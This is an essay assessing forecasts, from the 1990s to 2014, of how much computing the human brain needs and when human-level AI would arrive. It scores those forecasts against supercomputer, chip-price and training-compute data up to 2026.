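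Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, extended the same argument. In 1999 he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) called these inputs "conservatively high" and expected $1,000 of computing to match the brain around 2023. Elsewhere in the essay, he expected personal computers to match it by around 2020.

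At the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil believed. Kurzweil answered that underestimating its complexity by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, a factor of a million by 17 years, and a factor of a billion by 26 years. With a constant doubling time of one year, the delays would be 10, 20 and 30 years. Kurzweil's were shorter because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. If each doubling took 2.5 years, a billionfold error would delay the forecast by about 75 years.

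Kurzweil's answer also covered only the hardware. If the brain were a billion times more intricate than he thought, researchers trying to copy it would have far more to discover, and faster computers might not help them enough. He accepted that hardware was a "necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to come largely from scanning brains and copying their design.

Forecasters could extend a growth curve for computers, but nobody had one for progress in understanding the brain. Bostrom estimated how many years neuroscientists would need to learn enough of the brain's basic principles for programmers to use them: "A wild guess: something like fifteen years." That put the date at 2012, but the knowledge would arrive 15 years late if the guess was too low by a factor of two, and 135 years late if it was too low by a factor of ten.

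He did have reasons to think there was not too much to learn. When researchers redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that cortex became sensitive to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can process touch when they read Braille. If the cortex starts out as a fairly general-purpose learner, neuroscientists need to find only its learning rules, perhaps as few as two or three, and a modest amount of inborn structure. But this is little help in predicting how fast they will find them. On that question, he pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and that neuroscientists would soon have better scanners, multi-electrode recordings and faster computers, but neither point is enough to estimate the number of years.

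He also thought that backpropagation, the usual way of training artificial neural networks, worked for a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. AI developers later used it to train networks with billions of connections, without having to wait for the discoveries about the brain whose timing he was trying to predict.

### A probability that came eleven years later

In the abstract, Bostrom said he would outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In a postscript of March 2008, he wrote that he would put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. He explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that someone could also outline a case against.

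The paper's first readers could not have known this figure. The December 1997 version also says that it outlines a case, so a careful reader might have noticed that it presents one side. But it gives no probability for superintelligence. It says that the hardware will "likely" exist before 2025, that leading AI laboratories should have it within ten years after that, and that the necessary neuroscience might be available within fifteen years. It also says that superintelligence would follow human-level AI before very long. These estimates add up to a date of about 2035 at the latest, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that Bostrom thought superintelligence by about then was more likely than not.

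Two months earlier, Bostrom (1997) had said in *Genius dogs*, a mailing list post, that the paper would explain why superintelligence "might very well" come within 30 or 40 years or sooner. That phrase could mean a 30% chance or a 70% chance.

A forecast can fall below 50% even when every step in the argument for it looks likely. Suppose four steps each have an 80% chance: the hardware arrives in time, AI researchers get access to it, the neuroscience is ready, and the resulting program works. If these chances are independent, the chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. Bostrom never published such a calculation. He was much surer of the hardware than of the rest, and in a later article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he predicted "with a rather high degree of confidence" that computer hardware would match the brain.

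The 2008 figure doesn't establish what he believed in 1997 either, because he gave it as his view at the time, after a decade that he noted had apparently brought no major breakthrough in general AI.

### How much of the brain to copy

In May 2005 the Brain Mind Institute in Lausanne and IBM launched Blue Brain, a project to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons from the neocortex in great detail, including the channels through which ions enter and leave each cell. The simulation was to run on a computer that performed 22.8 × 10^12 operations per second. In a postscript that October, Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, about 200 times his original upper bound. This figure fits a brain of 10^10 neurons, but with the 10^11 he had used in 1997, the result is 2 × 10^20.

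Blue Brain's figure was two hundred times higher than Bostrom's earlier one because its designers had decided to copy more of what goes on inside neurons, not because anyone had discovered that neurons compute more. Bostrom said that if the project succeeded, it would provide hard evidence of an upper bound, since it would show that this much computing was enough. An estimate based on reproducing the function of early auditory processing had again given 10^14 for the whole brain. The gap between his lowest and highest figures had grown from three orders of magnitude to five.

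Kurzweil's estimates varied in the same way. According to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Kurzweil's 2005 estimates included 10^14 from a model of how people locate sounds and 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. For a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a personality, Kurzweil gave an upper bound of 10^19, which allowed 1,000 calculations for each signal crossing a synapse to capture interactions in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. In *Long Live AI*, an article from about the same time, Kurzweil used 10^16 for a functional equivalent of all the brain's regions.

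In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked how much detail an emulation would need. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and building software that behaves in essentially the same way. They listed eleven levels of detail at which this might be possible, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions, and estimated the computing power for most of them. They then extended two price trends to find the earliest year in which $1 million would buy a fast enough computer. Computing per dollar grew tenfold every 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend and every 6.4 years on the trend for ordinary computers.

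| What the software would track | Operations per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons (level 3) | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Individual neurons, their connections and firing (level 4) | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron (level 5) | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
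| Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules as well (level 6) | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| States of protein complexes as well (level 8) | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| Individual molecules (level 10) | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

A project with $1 billion could have the hardware about 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend, or 19 years earlier on the other trend. All these dates assume that the price trends continue, and they cover only the hardware. Emulation also requires scanning a whole brain and turning the images into working software. Sandberg and Bostrom thought progress on some of these tasks was harder to forecast than progress in computers, because few researchers worked on them and no mass market paid for them.

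In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants thought that emulation would require levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that parts of the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Levels 4 to 6 correspond to 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second. Carlsmith noticed that the lower figure may be ten times too low, because the roadmap's own method gives 10^15 connections × 10 operations × 1,000 time steps per second, or 10^19.

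Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that exact numbers were unnecessary because another order of magnitude would add only about five years. Bostrom had made the same argument in 1997, but it is much weaker here because the seven orders of magnitude between levels 4 and 6 amount to 25 years on the faster trend and 45 on the slower one. The choice of trend is also uncertain, so the dates range from 2019 to 2087.

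*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5, which models the electrophysiology of neurons, is detailed enough. On the supercomputer trend, the hardware would arrive well before then. On the ordinary computer trend, the hardware for level 5 would cost $1 million in 2068, and only a billion-dollar project would have it by 2049.

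How detailed a brain emulation must be depends partly on whether the brain has a level that software can simulate while ignoring everything below it. A program that emulates an old computer can track bits and ignore the electric currents in the chips, because the currents affect the result only through the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation might be impossible if the brain has no such level. They proposed to find out by emulating small neural systems at several levels of detail and comparing each emulation with the original.

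The choice of level also depends on how well people understand the brain. A coarser model needs less computing power but a better understanding of what each part does. The first emulation might need more detail than later ones, because its builders would not yet know what they could safely leave out. This supports Yudkowsky's criticism of Moravec, that the computing power AI requires depends on how much its designers understand.

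The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how a lack of knowledge can hold back emulation. It has only 302 neurons, and scientists published a map of their connections in 1986, but according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulated worm by 2020 that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. If level 5 needs 10^22 operations per second for 10^11 neurons, then 302 neurons would proportionally need about 3 × 10^13. Carlsmith mentions a graphics processor that cost around $10,000 and could perform about 10^14 operations per second, so computing power was probably not the main obstacle.

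### How much would be enough

Carlsmith dropped the requirement that the computer resemble a brain. He asked what speed, in FLOP/s, would be enough to perform any task a human brain performs, given the right software. He compared this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

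He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four kinds of estimate. One added up the computing needed to model the signals between brain cells. Another scaled up from a part of the brain that machines could already imitate, as Moravec had done. A third used physical limits. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain can erase at most roughly 10^22 bits per second. The last used the brain's communication capacity, but he did not examine those estimates closely.

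Carlsmith relied most on modelling the signals between neurons. He took the brain to have 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signal per second on average. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second, and the simplest model of a synapse needs one operation for each. After considering more complicated models of synapses, neuron firing, and learning, he found a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.

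The signalling rate explains much of the difference from Bostrom, who had used 100 per second. Carlsmith thought this too high, partly because firing uses energy. According to a 2003 study by Peter Lennie that he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Bostrom's multiplication gives 2.5 × 10^15 with a rate of 1 per second and 2.5 × 10^14, close to his lower bound, with 0.1. Measurements of the brain could narrow this disagreement.

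Other differences came from the units. Bostrom's unrounded figure is 12.5 times Kurzweil's 1999 estimate. He assumed five times as many connections and half the signalling rate, and counted five bits per signal where Kurzweil counted one calculation. In a 1996 estimate that Carlsmith reviews, Robert Freitas started with 10^14 bits per second and divided by 64, because supercomputers handled numbers in 64-bit blocks. The same division would have made Bostrom's upper bound 4 × 10^15.

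Experts also disagreed about how much of a neuron's internal activity matters, and better data might not be enough to settle this. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe and change everything. They found interesting patterns in the data but could not recover how the chip processed information. With so little evidence available, experts' answers depended largely on where they started. Carlsmith noticed that some started from a simple model and asked for evidence that it needed more detail, while others started from the brain's full biological complexity and asked for evidence that anything could be left out.

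Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be required. This leaves a probability of somewhat under one half that the requirement lies in the six orders of magnitude in between. At the doubling times Bostrom had used, computing power would take 20 to 30 years to grow by that much. Carlsmith warned that neuroscientists had no consensus and that the experts willing to talk to him might have leaned towards low figures.

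| Estimate | Operations per second | Orders of magnitude | Main reason for the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1997 | 10^14 to 10^17 | 3 | Copying neurons in groups or one by one |
| Bostrom, 2005 | 10^14 to 2 × 10^19 | 5 | Copying the inside of neurons as well |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^14 to 10^19 | 5 | Reproducing the brain's functions or a personality |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, levels 4 to 6 | 10^18 to 10^25 | 7 | Copying down to the firing of neurons or to their chemistry |
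| Sandberg and Bostrom, levels 3 to 10 | 10^15 to 10^43 | 28 | Copying groups of neurons or single molecules |
| Carlsmith, plausible range | 10^13 to 10^17 | 4 | Numbers of signals, and the computing needed for each |

The ranges widened up to 2008 mainly because researchers considered copying the brain in more detail. Carlsmith's range is narrower than the roadmap's because performing the brain's tasks may not require copying its chemistry. His range is still wider than Bostrom's original one, and it extends further if one includes the chance Carlsmith gave to requirements above 10^17.

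The many published estimates between 10^14 and 10^17 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because most come from the same method, multiplying a count of synapses by a signalling rate. Carlsmith pointed out that if this method is wrong, none of those estimates is a good guide.

All of these figures are for running a finished system. Training one can take far more compute. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needed about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was already using his estimates of the brain's compute to work out how much training compute human-level AI might need.

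## When the predicted hardware arrived

Both of Bostrom's windows for the fastest supercomputer were right. A machine passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005, and another passed 10^17 in 2018. Moravec's forecast of a $1,000 machine with 10^14 operations per second before 2030 is harder to score. As of December 2026, it has come true under some ways of counting operations and dollars, but no machine at that price comes close to the memory he also specified.

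### The fastest machines

Twice a year the TOP500 project ranks the world's 500 fastest known supercomputers. It uses Linpack, a test of solving a very large system of equations with 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. The last row of the table includes the extra factor of ten that Bostrom thought precise timing might require. He expected that factor would add three to five years.

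| Operations per second | Bostrom's dates | First machine to pass | List | Linpack speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | BlueGene/L | June 2005 | 1.37 × 10^14 |
| 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | Summit | June 2018 | 1.22 × 10^17 |
| 10^18 | 2018 to 2029 | Frontier | June 2022 | 1.10 × 10^18 |

IBM developed BlueGene/L with the US nuclear weapons agency. It had just doubled the machine's size when BlueGene/L passed the first threshold in TOP500's *June 2005* (2005). By November IBM had doubled it again, to 2.81 × 10^14, and no other computer had yet reached 10^14, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2005). In his postscript of 30 October 2005, Bostrom gives a figure of 2.6 × 10^14 and remarks that hardware had now exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee owned both later machines. TOP500 (2018) announced Summit, and Frontier led the ranking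 in TOP500's *Highlights* (2022).

These successes are not independent, because Bostrom extended one trend from one starting point. But the trend held. The top speed was 1.5 × 10^12 in December 1997, and it doubled about every 14 months up to BlueGene/L, every 16 months from there to Summit, and every 15 months from Summit to Frontier. All three doubling times are within the 12 to 18 months he assumed, even though he had thought nobody could rely on Moore's law after 2012.

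Extrapolating the trend also gave a more accurate forecast than IBM's plan. In August 2000 Bostrom reported that IBM was working on a Blue Gene computer that would exceed 10^15 operations per second and be ready around 2005. The 2005 machine reached a little over a quarter of that speed. Bostrom's doubling times give a range of 0.6 × 10^14 to 3.8 × 10^14 operations per second for the end of 2005, which includes the actual figure.

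Moravec's earlier dates for expensive machines held up too. In 1978 he expected $10 million to buy 10^12 operations per second by 2000. In 1998 the US Department of Energy ordered an $85 million machine for delivery in 2000 that was to perform 10^13 operations per second, which works out to $8.5 million per 10^12. *Mind Children* forecast 10^13 for $10 million before 2010. Moravec recalled that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13. He added that the supercomputers of the early 2000s were not available for robotics work.

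After 2022 the speed of the top machine grew much more slowly. LineShine, in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 with 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second (TOP500, 2026), only twice Frontier's speed four years earlier. According to Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), LineShine kept first place in November on a list with the fewest new systems in 33 years, while AI data centres took up new hardware. Part of the slowdown began before 2022. In the year to June 2018 the combined speed of all 500 machines grew 63%, which TOP500's *Highlights* (2018) described as well below the trend up to 2013.

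The largest computers are now outside the ranking. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the total is around 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second. That is almost 700 times LineShine's Linpack speed, although the Colossus 2 figure is a theoretical peak and is for much shorter numbers. Bostrom had expected AI researchers to have slower machines than the best supercomputer laboratories, but by 2026 AI companies had larger machines than those laboratories.

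The choice of test also matters. Frontier reached 6.86 × 10^18 on a version of Linpack that allows numbers with fewer digits for part of the work, six times its ordinary Linpack speed. On HPCG, a test in which computers spend much of their time fetching scattered numbers from memory, the best result in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) is LineShine's 2.2 × 10^16, 1% of its Linpack speed. No machine has reached 10^17 on that test, although Bostrom's window closed two years ago. Linpack is the usual yardstick and probably the fairest one for a forecast that simply extended supercomputer speeds. But simulating a brain might well be more like running HPCG, because each neuron takes signals from thousands of others.

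### What $1,000 buys

Epoch AI calculated that the average dollar spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. This unit multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits, so dividing by 16 gives the speed on 16-bit numbers:

1.4 × 10^12 ÷ 16 × 1,000 dollars = 8.8 × 10^13 operations per second

This is about an eighth less than Moravec's 10^14. But consumer prices in the United States have roughly doubled since 1998, so his $1,000 is equivalent to about $2,000 today. Many AI chips also process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

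| Length of the numbers | $1,000 in current dollars | $1,000 in 1998 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.9 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| 8 bits | 1.8 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^14 |

Epoch AI's quarterly data, converted to 1998 dollars and counting operations on 16-bit numbers, cross 10^14 around the beginning of 2025, five years ahead of Moravec's deadline. This count would overstate performance with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, because AI chips devote most of their circuits to shorter ones. Moravec based his estimate on detecting edges in camera images, which doesn't need many decimal places, so 16-bit operations seem a reasonable substitute for his instructions.

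These prices are for chips that companies buy in bulk for tens of thousands of dollars each, and they exclude the rest of the computer. They also depend on whose profit margin the buyer pays. Google gets its own TPU v6e chips at cost, so $1,000 buys it about 2.3 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second.

An individual buyer might consider a graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 5080, which performs more than 10^14 16-bit operations per second. At its list price of $999, the card alone would meet the target even in current dollars. But *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026) found it selling for twice that in October 2026, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics card prices rose 35% in three months, so price-performance got worse for ordinary buyers in the second half of 2026.

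Moravec had general-purpose processors in mind. If graphics chips don't count, the forecast has not come true, because a general-purpose processor at this price falls short of 10^14 by at least a factor of ten.

The RTX 5080 also falls short on memory. It has 16 gigabytes, about one six-thousandth of the 10^14 bytes (100 terabytes) that Moravec called for. That is one byte for more than 6,000 operations per second, instead of the one-to-one ratio that Moravec and Bostrom had relied on. Memory is the harder target to meet on graphics cards, although Bostrom had expected it to be speed. Disks could hold 100 terabytes more cheaply, but reading all of it would take far longer than the second or so that a one-to-one ratio implies.

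A $1,000 machine with 100 terabytes of fast memory looks very unlikely by 2030. It is debatable how much this counts against Moravec, because the 100-terabyte figure rests on an assumption of one byte per synapse.

### The price of an hour

A forecast in terms of a $1,000 machine also assumes that nobody would pay more. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, asked instead what it would cost to run brain-level hardware for an hour. Grace converted Moravec's 100 million MIPS into FLOP/s with a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers, which gave 3 × 10^13. Computing cost about $3 for each 10^9 FLOP/s of capacity, and a machine that lasts three years runs for about 26,000 hours:

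$3 × 30,000 ÷ 26,000 hours ≈ $3 an hour

If Moravec was right about the brain and hardware mattered much more than software, Grace wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". At $100 an hour for human labour, the hardware would have become cheaper than a person in about 2009. Grace didn't understand why Moravec had waited for a $1,000 machine. A machine that replaced a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth about $1 million, and one at that price would have arrived over a decade earlier.

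Other estimates of the brain's computing power gave very different prices. Kurzweil's 10^16 came to $1,000 an hour. Most participants at the 2007 Oxford workshop on brain emulation had favoured three levels of detail, which came to $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. Assuming that prices would keep falling tenfold every four years, Grace calculated that these three levels would reach $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 and 2055.

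The first of these dates is close enough to check. At Epoch AI's prices for the end of 2025, chips that perform 10^18 16-bit operations per second cost $11 million, or about $430 an hour over three years. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, the hourly cost will fall to $100 in 2029, two years later than Grace expected. By the same method, the computing power Moravec estimated costs a little over one cent an hour.

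### How fast computing became cheaper

Measured price-performance has improved more slowly than forecasters assumed in the 1990s.

| What doubled | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, as forecasters assumed | 1990s onward | 12 to 18 months |
| Speed of the fastest supercomputer | 1997 to 2022 | 15 months |
| Speed of the fastest supercomputer | 2022 to 2026 | 4 years |
| Performance per dollar, graphics processors (Epoch AI) | 2006 to 2021 | 30 months |
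| Performance per dollar, AI chips bought (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 21 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time for recent chips has a 90% range of about 17 to 28 months. The improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then about doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newest chips. A longer comparison gives a similar pace. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is about 200 times as fast. It therefore offers 37 times the performance per dollar, a doubling every 21 months.

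Moravec's date came out so well because he had left some slack. As Grace noted, the line on his graph reached 10^14 for $1,000 in about 2020, so a forecast of "before 2030" could still come true after several years of slower progress. In 2009, when a home computer ran at about 10,000 MIPS, Moravec thought that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

The other reason is that the kind of computing changed. Personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997. Going from there to what $1,000 bought at the end of 2025 takes about 20 doublings in 28 years, or one every 17 months, which is faster than either measured price trend in the table. The difference came from replacing general-purpose processors with graphics chips and using number formats with fewer bits. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that special number formats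 and circuits added to the steady gains in speed. Moravec's smooth curve did not include such one-off gains, and without them his predicted date would probably have been too early.

The price of computing ended up between the two trends that Sandberg and Bostrom had extended. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought about 9 × 10^16 16-bit operations per second, roughly 30 times what their trend for ordinary computers implied and 1/800 of what their supercomputer trend implied. Their earlier date for a $1 million machine with 10^18 operations per second, 2019, was therefore too early.

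### An error band for a trend

None of these forecasters calculated how far computing progress was likely to deviate from its trend. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) developed a method for doing this and tested it on the historical prices of many technologies.

The usual way to extend Moore's law is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost. This treats any departure from the line as temporary, so that a bad year has no effect on the forecast for the distant future. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

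log of next year's cost = log of this year's cost + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative when a technology gets cheaper. The shock is the part nobody can predict. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a shock in one year shifts the path for all later years. The forecast starts from today's cost and adds the average past drift for each year ahead.

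The forecast can go wrong because shocks accumulate and because the forecaster has only a limited history from which to estimate the drift. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of past yearly changes, then

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from the shocks. On its own it would make the error grow with the square root of time, since good and bad years partly cancel out. The term τ²/m comes from a mistake about the drift, which doesn't cancel out because it repeats every year. With 10 years of past changes and a forecast 10 years ahead, the two terms are equal.

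Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer, each using six years of prices to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted, apparently because a year of unusually fast or slow improvement tends to be followed by another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra parameter, the same for every technology, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well.

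They chose the parameter's value, 0.63, to match the errors, which partly explains the good fit. Averaging over the individual price histories gave 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. They also left out 13 of the 66 technologies they started with, such as nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs did not fall significantly over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out.

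Their data for transistors allow a 20-year forecast for computing. The drift is −0.50 a year, which halves the cost about every 17 months, and K is 0.24. There are 38 years of prices, so m is 37. After 20 years the expected change in the logarithm is −10, which means that transistors become about 22,000 times cheaper. The typical error is

0.24 × √(20 + 20²/37) = 1.33

Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises the standard deviation to 1.81. An 80% band extends 1.28 times this far on each side, or 2.32, and e^2.32 is about 10. The forecast is therefore for transistors to become between 2,200 and 220,000 times cheaper, with a 10% chance of a result below that range and a 10% chance of one above it. At the forecast pace, a factor of ten is equivalent to being 4.6 years early or late. A 95% band is a factor of 35 each way, or about seven years.

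Bostrom's window for 10^17 was nine years wide, almost the same as the 80% band for a forecast 20 years ahead. He used no statistics, but the window was about as wide as a good statistical method would have made it for the hardware alone. (Supercomputers and transistors are different things, so the agreement is only rough.)

The method can also produce a band that is too narrow. Over 15 years, the transistor figures imply an improvement of about 1,800 times, with a 95% band of a factor of 19 either way. The performance per dollar of graphics processors rose only about 70 times between 2006 and 2021, which is below the band. This is not a clean test, because there is more to a graphics processor than its transistors, but the direction of the miss fits Farmer and Lafond's own data, in which progress at the longest horizons tended to be slower than predicted.

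### Enough hardware, no human-level AI

BlueGene/L passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005. In a postscript to his paper that year, Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years. In the original paper, he had blamed the field's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s on weak hardware and had expected that cause to disappear.

Grace pointed out that if computers had clearly passed the level of the brain and nothing had followed, hardware could not be the only thing that mattered, and one might expect human-level AI later than before. But 2005 was a poor test of this, because BlueGene/L belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory, while Moravec's company was building vehicles that navigated with about 10^9 operations per second, which he compared to the brain of a guppy. By 2015 the test was much better, because anyone could spend a few dollars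 an hour to rent the computing power Moravec had estimated was needed. Human-level AI still hadn't followed. Either the software was missing or Moravec's estimate was too low, and we can't tell which from the hardware record.

A speed of 10^14 operations per second might be enough to run an intelligent program but far too slow to create one. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. BlueGene/L at its November 2005 speed would have needed about 56,000 years to perform them. Colossus 2 could do it in four days at its theoretical peak, though real training runs fall well short of the peak. Moravec imagined factory computers only a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, whereas Colossus 2 has about 15 million times the speed he thought a robot would need.

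Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of this growth on a logarithmic scale, and cheaper chips account for the rest. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs rise 3.5 times a year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the measured growth.

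The forecasters of the 1990s either assumed a fixed budget or, like Moravec, doubted that anyone would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These sums cover both training models and running them for customers.

Meanwhile, better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If chips improved 1.49 times a year, they account for less than a third of that fall on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came from better algorithms, cheaper ways of running models and competition between sellers. Epoch AI's data show a similar gap in the year to November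 2026, when the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times and the computing capacity behind it grew 2.6 times.

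## Publicly stated dates for human-level AI, 1993 to 2014

Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each published a forecast of when machine intelligence would arrive. Vinge gave a range of years in 1993, Kurzweil has long named a single year, 2029, and Legg described a probability distribution in 2009. As of December 2026, none of these forecasts has been resolved. Researchers have also collected dozens of similar forecasts by other people, many of whom predicted human-level AI about 20 years from when they were writing.

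### Vinge's interval

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would appear within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge added fixed dates, writing, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." This range ends seven years after the thirty-year period, which ran out in March 2023. Vinge also quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

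Vinge thought the event could come about in four ways: a computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might work so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect. The third makes the forecast hard to resolve, because Vinge thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and a person working with today's AI can do far more. If the event requires a machine that is better than people at every kind of thinking, it had not happened by December 2026, although AI systems now surpass the best people in parts of mathematics.

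The event did not happen before the start of Vinge's interval, which ends in four years. He never said how unlikely a date outside it would be. A 10% chance of a date beyond each end would make the interval an 80% range, while a 1% chance would make it a 98% range, a much bolder forecast.

Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines, a supercomputer maker, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years (2002 to 2032). Vinge expected software development to involve many false starts and to succeed only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. That should have put his interval later than the workshop's hardware dates, yet it ends in 2030, two years before theirs.

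A minority at the workshop suspected that computers might be ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge thought that if they were right, hardware progress might level off and the event might never happen. Taken literally, his statement that he would be surprised if it happened after 2030 doesn't cover the possibility that it never happens.

In 2003 Vinge still considered the range reasonable. In notes from that year, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that people might never manage to write the software, however fast the hardware became. By then he considered this the strongest argument against the singularity. He suggested, half in jest, that the effectiveness of software grows at most with the logarithm of hardware speed. Each tenfold gain in speed would then add at most the same fixed amount, and exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear progress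 in what computers can do.

### Kurzweil's year

Kurzweil wrote that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with a computer and with people, and the computer passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, cite Kurzweil's prediction as an example of one already stated in a form that people can check. According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that a computer would pass "by the end of the 2020s", and that passing would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans".

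In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The proceeds go to a charity the winner chooses. *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out general rules and leaves the details to a committee. The protocol, which *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes, calls for three judges. Each judge interviews the computer and three people for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews.

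The Turing test in Kurzweil's bet is much harder than a short chat. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a different version of the test. Kurzweil tried the chatbot and found it lacking, although a genuine pass would have won him the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000 and reports that Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

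The bet was still open in September 2025, when forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor* (2020) gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass in time. A separate Metaculus question asked when an AI would pass a long test with well-informed, adversarial judges. The median answer was April 2029 and the upper quartile was December 2033, which implies a chance between 50% and 75% of a pass before 2030. The questions had different rules and different numbers of forecasters, 524 for the bet and 174 for the other test.

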